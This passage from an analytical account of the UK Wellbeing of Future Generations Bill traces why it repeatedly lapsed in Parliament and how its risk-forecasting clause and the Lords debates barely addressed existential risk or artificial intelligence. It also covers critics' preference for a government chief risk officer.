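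Permission to introduce a bill does not guarantee it a debate. The provisional date for the second reading was 11 September, but Parliament did not publish the Bill's text until 5 November. In January 2021, Bird and Fell were still writing that the second reading was due, but the session ended that spring without one. The campaign may have missed a better option. Three of Lucas's co-sponsors (Fell, Anna McMorrin and Philippa Whitford) had come in the top 20 of the Commons ballot the previous winter, and using one of their places would have given the Bill a stronger claim to parliamentary time, though possibly not a debate.

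Fell took over in the next session. As a Conservative, he was better placed than Lucas to approach the government, but he used a weaker procedure, in which he only read out the Bill's title, on 21 June 2021. He made his case in print instead, arguing that Covid had killed many people in Barrow, a heavily industrial area, because their health was already poor. He said the Bill would help the government's own plans to "level up" poorer regions, rebuild after the pandemic and reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050.

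His main argument was about money. He wrote that it cost the country £1 million on average to "produce" one Big Issue vendor, because 80 per cent of vendors had grown up in local authority care, which cost up to £250,000 a year. Much of that £1 million must be the cost of care itself, which the state pays years before anyone becomes homeless. The Bill would have saved that money only if it led to fewer children needing care. The Bill would only have required public bodies to account for the share of their budgets that went to prevention, but Fell told readers it would reserve part of each budget for prevention.

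Fell expected a second reading on 10 September 2021, but it did not take place that day. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations (No. 2) Bill 2021-22* shows that the bill was last listed for 10 December, and it lapsed when the session ended.

That left Bird's own Bill, which reached the Commons in February 2022 with Fell as its sponsor. It had spent more than seven months in the Lords after its second reading there, and the session was nearly over. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2021-22* gives 6 May as the date for its Commons second reading, but Parliament had ended the session on 28 April.

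Bird had worried about this, and had asked the Lords not to let the Bill die "simply because the Government cannot make the time". Ministers could have found time for a bill they wanted, and without their help it would probably have made little difference if the Bill had arrived earlier. Bird introduced it again on 8 July 2022, and it was still waiting for a second reading when that session ended in October 2023.

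### Scotland, West Yorkshire and Labour's promise

Bird had some reason to think a failed bill could be useful. An earlier bill of his, to give tenants credit for paying their rent on time, never became law, but he believed it had changed how lenders treated them. The APPG's staff made a similar claim about the future generations campaign's influence in Scotland.

They had helped Whitford, a Scottish National Party MP, to write a resolution for a future generations law, which the party's conference passed in November 2020. The party then promised a Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill, and after the Scottish Greens joined the government in 2021, the Green minister Patrick Harvie became responsible for appointing a commissioner. The APPG's staff gave their group 95 per cent of the credit and thought there was only a minimal chance of this happening without it. That seems much too confident,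 because other organisations were already pressing for a law on sustainable development, and Bird had praised the Scottish government's attention to wellbeing in *The new decade offers a unique opportunity for decision-makers* months before the resolution.

The results have also been slight. The Scottish government consulted on a law, and its *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill* describes how it studied the Welsh commissioner. But by October 2025, the plan for a commissioner was in an individual member's bill (Scottish Parliament, 2025). Two months later, Hilton reported minimal progress and thought a new commissioner was possible but somewhat unlikely.

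The English mayor was Tracy Brabin of West Yorkshire, who had taken an interest in the campaign as a Labour MP. In 2021 the APPG's staff listed her among signs that the idea was spreading to local government, and claimed only a small role. Hilton did not include West Yorkshire among the policy changes he followed up in 2025. The staff also found that speakers in Parliament were using the phrase "future generations" 3.6 times as often as in 2013. They admitted this was only partly their doing, and growing attention to climate change could account for much of it.

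Labour's 2019 manifesto promised a future generations wellbeing bill inspired by the Welsh Act, as Lord Watson reminded the Lords in 2021. But Labour lost that election, and by the time it took office in July 2024 it had a different leader and manifesto. The APPG was not registered at the time, so it was in no position to press the new government. Labour does not appear to have revived the promise, and Bird seems not to have introduced another version of his bill since 2022. The Fairness Foundation, a charity that campaigns against inequality, has since argued for a UK commissioner in The Big Issue.

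## How far extreme risks and artificial intelligence featured

Extreme risks had a small place in the Bill, and artificial intelligence (AI) had almost none. One clause would have required the government to assess the worst dangers of the next 25 years. Bird's notes to the Bill mention existential risk, which CSER studies, only once. Two peers mentioned AI in the 2020 debate, and none did in 2021.

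### The risk clause

Clause 16 of the May 2021 version would have required the futures and forecasting report to assess "high-impact, low-probability risks, environmental risks, global risks" and any risks that might emerge or grow. The government would also have had to explain how it made the assessment.

An assessment made under the Bill in 2021 would have run to at least 2046, while one with the National Risk Register's two-year horizon would have stopped at 2023. The longer horizon matters most for dangers that depend on technology nobody has built yet, and less for pandemics, which can arrive in any year. The effective altruists who criticised the Bill in 2022 pointed out that the government's assessments had proved inadequate for Covid even though it fell well within the two-year horizon.

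The report would also have been infrequent, because the clause tied it to general elections. If the 2021 version had become law, the first report would not have been due until the summer of 2025. Bird's notes listed a change of prime minister as a second trigger, but the clause did not include it. AI changed a great deal between 2021 and 2025, so a report on this schedule would have been a slow way to keep track of it.

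Neither "existential" nor "artificial intelligence" appears in the clauses or schedules. In his notes to the 2021 version, Bird wrote that the purpose of the forecasting provisions was preparedness for "existential risk", but he did not define the term or mention AI. He repeated that sentence in his notes to the 2022 version and did not mention AI in their commentary on clause 16. Both sets of notes name poverty, climate change and pandemics as the problems the Bill should help to reduce.

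The list of experts suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of environmental risks. The minister would have had to take account of advice from the UK's Committee on Climate Change, the United Nations climate panel and an international panel on biodiversity, but not from any equivalent body for pandemics, nuclear weapons or AI. A minister could still have consulted experts on those risks, and the ministers promoting the future generations principle would have had to ensure that the report built on the Government Office for Science's work on future trends.

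The most extreme outcome the Bill named was "total economic collapse", and the Office for Budget Responsibility would have had to estimate its likelihood. In his notes, Bird proposed that the Office use superforecasting, in which people with a good record of prediction put probabilities on events and revise them as news comes in. He wanted forecasts for 25 years or more ahead, and gave a future pandemic and a financial crisis as examples. This was optimistic, because the tournaments that made the method known mostly covered events within a year or so, and nobody had built up a record of good forecasts over 25 years.

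The Bill's exemptions for defence and national security covered more than impact assessments. The minister could have left sensitive material out of the published report, and the Commission could not have investigated whether an intelligence service was following the future generations principle. These are ordinary precautions, but they would have applied to much of what a government does about nuclear weapons, biological attack and military AI, so the public might have learned least about some of the worst risks.

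### "Global risks" or "existential risks"

Sam Hilton wrote in 2022 that he had consulted CSER staff while drafting the section on risks, and that they advised him to write "global risks" instead of "existential risks". He recalled, though he was not certain, that they thought it better to keep the "existential risks" brand out of the Bill.

The advice is surprising, because CSER's 2018 paper had called for any new institution to have an explicit duty to consider existential risks, and had noted that public bodies covered by the Welsh Act did not seem to be considering them. The staff's reasons were presumably tactical, since most of the Bill's supporters cared about child poverty, homelessness or the climate, and talk of human extinction might have put some of them off.

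The critics of 2022 thought it was a serious fault that the bill did not explicitly mention existential risks. They accepted that "high-impact, low-probability risks" implicitly covered these, but argued that governments had neglected them for so long that the law should name them. They added that a mention in the explanatory notes carries little legal weight. Hilton replied that the wording was deliberate.

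The criticism seems right about the text of the bill. A minister could have satisfied clause 16 with chapters on floods, influenza and cyber attacks, without asking whether anything might kill everyone. A worldwide recession is a global risk too. The clause did not require the minister to rank risks by how bad they could be, or to give any space to the very worst.

However, adding "existential" to the clause without defining it might not have helped much. In the 2020 debate, Lord Howarth used the word for a list of dangers that began with the cumulative effects of austerity, and a minister could have read it just as loosely. The drafters could have solved this with a two-line definition, which seems unlikely to have deterred anyone from supporting a bill with 44 clauses.

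The critics also doubted that a general law about the future would do much for extreme risks, whatever its wording. They expected the better-off to dominate the Bill's national consultation and steer it towards their own concerns, so that catastrophic risks would get little attention unless influential people already cared about them. They also thought research was much more likely than a public conversation to uncover a new kind of catastrophe. If the aim was to reduce existential risk, they argued, it would be better to design an institution for that purpose.

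The critics suspected that AI and pandemics would need different institutions. For pandemics, they believed governments were too slow to take several useful measures. For AI, even effective altruists had not agreed on what governments should do. The critics also noted that people who increase catastrophic risks, including those from AI, often do not pay for the danger they create. If regulation made them pay, they would have a strong reason to be careful. The Bill contained no such regulation. Ministers might have learned from its forecast that a company was building something dangerous, but the Bill would have given the company no reason to stop.

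Hilton agreed that different fields might need different approaches, and said that the APPG's secretariat had been moving in that direction since August 2021.

### The chief risk officer

The critics preferred to start from a proposal by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. The Centre wanted the government to adopt the "three lines of defence" model that banks and other large organisations use. In its usual form, the people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate risk office checks their work, and independent auditors check both. The Centre proposed a government chief risk officer and an Office for Risk Management.

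The critics wanted the chief risk officer to report to Parliament. The basic weakness they saw in clause 16 was that a minister would write the forecast and departments would write the plans, all under short-term political pressure. A department that had failed to prepare for something would have had little reason to draw attention to it.

The ventilator shortage that Lord Bourne described shows what a chief risk officer might add to the Bill. Under the Bill, the health department would have had to publish a plan, and the Future Generations Commission might have noticed the gap while reviewing thousands of other objectives. The officer would have had the narrower job of checking, a year later, whether anyone had bought the ventilators. Ministers could still have refused to spend the money, but they would have been less likely to forget the problem.

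Hilton strongly agreed with this proposal, and disclosed that he had written that part of the Centre's paper. He was the campaign's most active effective altruist, and he wanted the same reform as its most detailed critics, but they disagreed about whether Bird's Bill was also worth having.

### March 2020: two peers mention AI

Twenty-one peers spoke in the second-reading debate of 13 March 2020, according to Parallel Parliament. The Labour peer Lord Howarth was the first to mention AI. He spoke of "looming existential risks" and doubted whether democracy could deal with them. The risks he listed included debt, population growth, mass migration, nuclear weapons, biological warfare, natural and engineered pandemics, toxic waste, climate change, AI, and a technological ingenuity that far exceeded human wisdom. He also feared the extinction of the human spirit, which he blamed on certain political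 leaders and mass consumerism.

Howarth also cited *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that came out that month. He drew on its point that people once expected the apocalypse to come from God or nature, whereas the main risks now are man-made, so better policy could in principle prevent them. He did not mention that Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from AI and about one in a thousand from climate change. A bill based on those figures would have looked very different from Bird's. Howarth wondered what one country could achieve without much better international co-ordination.

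Lord Giddens, a Labour peer and sociologist, took up the point about AI. He called it a huge part of the future but thought its course "essentially unknown", which he saw as a reason to plan further ahead. He also suggested that AI could help scientists analyse a virus's genetic make-up and find treatments sooner, and said that Chinese researchers had already made some progress.

Lord Rees had written about the dangers of new technology for years, but he did not name AI or use the word "existential". He asked the government to extend the National Risk Register beyond the usual economic timescales, and to consider paying an "insurance premium" now against global threats that might emerge a century later. He told the House that a baby born that day could live into the 22nd century, while most investment decisions gave almost no weight to anything after about 2050. The Bill's minimum of 25 years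 was also short compared with that baby's possible lifetime.

Of all the speakers, Lord Crisp, a crossbencher, looked most closely at the risk report. He thought it could be a token exercise, or it could give Parliament a regular chance to discuss the big picture and pick up weak signals of trouble. Its value, he thought, would depend on whether anyone acted on it. He was thinking mainly about social policy, and his examples were childhood obesity, which had grown for years before the government did much about it, and the roughly 20,000 children excluded from school each year.

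Baroness Massey quoted CSER's 2018 paper on the rights of future generations and the need for cross-party support, but her speech was about giving children a say in policy, not about risk.

Lord True, replying for the government, said that Howarth's list of risks had slightly depressed him. He agreed with Giddens about balancing risk and opportunity, and warned that too rigid an approach could mean missing opportunities. He did not address AI or the length of the risk register.

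### June 2021: nobody does

The next full debate, in June 2021, had more speakers, but the Parallel Parliament transcript contains no mention of AI or existential risk. Howarth, Giddens and Rees did not speak. Backbenchers had an advisory limit of three minutes each, and most spoke about a subject they knew well, such as obesity, child mental health, social care, trade union bargaining or the climate.

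A few speakers came close to discussing extreme risks. Lord Bourne recalled the prime minister of Tuvalu telling him that the rising ocean would end his nation's existence. Lord Brooke thought the planet might strike back at a human population that had grown too large. Baroness Bull cited a Health Foundation paper that listed preparing for shocks such as pandemics among six reasons to plan ahead. Lord Mackay supported the Bill but had not worked out from it how a government could plan for the unexpected. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, talked about Scottish policing and the inequalities that Covid had exposed, but did not mention weapons.

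When peers discussed technology, they talked about the internet. Baroness Stroud worried about what social media was doing to children, and Bird about children's "digital separation from each other". Lord Holmes, a Conservative with interests in technology companies, told the House that the future was digital and asked how everyone could take part in it. No one who spoke at third reading mentioned AI or extreme risks either.

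The campaign's main public arguments, from the candidates' pledge to Simon Fell's articles, were also about poverty, health and the climate rather than the special concerns of its long-termist donors.

### Extreme risks and AI by other routes

The Bill took up only a minority of the APPG staff's time, and the group had more room to work on extreme risks outside it. Hilton wrote in 2022 that the group had helped bring about a government commitment to manage extreme risks better. He thought the Bill had helped somewhat by bringing the group a few more supporters. His claim is plausible but hard to test, since many people were asking the government for the same thing after Covid.

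Rees and Browne both sat on a House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning. Its December 2021 report called for a government chief risk officer, much as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had done. Over many months, the committee could examine the subject in far more detail than peers could in a debate on Bird's Bill, where each had three minutes to speak.

In November 2023 Lord Holmes introduced a separate private member's bill to regulate AI, which would have created an AI Authority to co-ordinate the work of existing regulators. It dealt more with the present development and use of AI than with human extinction. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it went no further before that summer's general election, and Holmes introduced it again in March 2025. Peers debated AI again in January 2026, nearly four years after passing Bird's Bill without mentioning AI.
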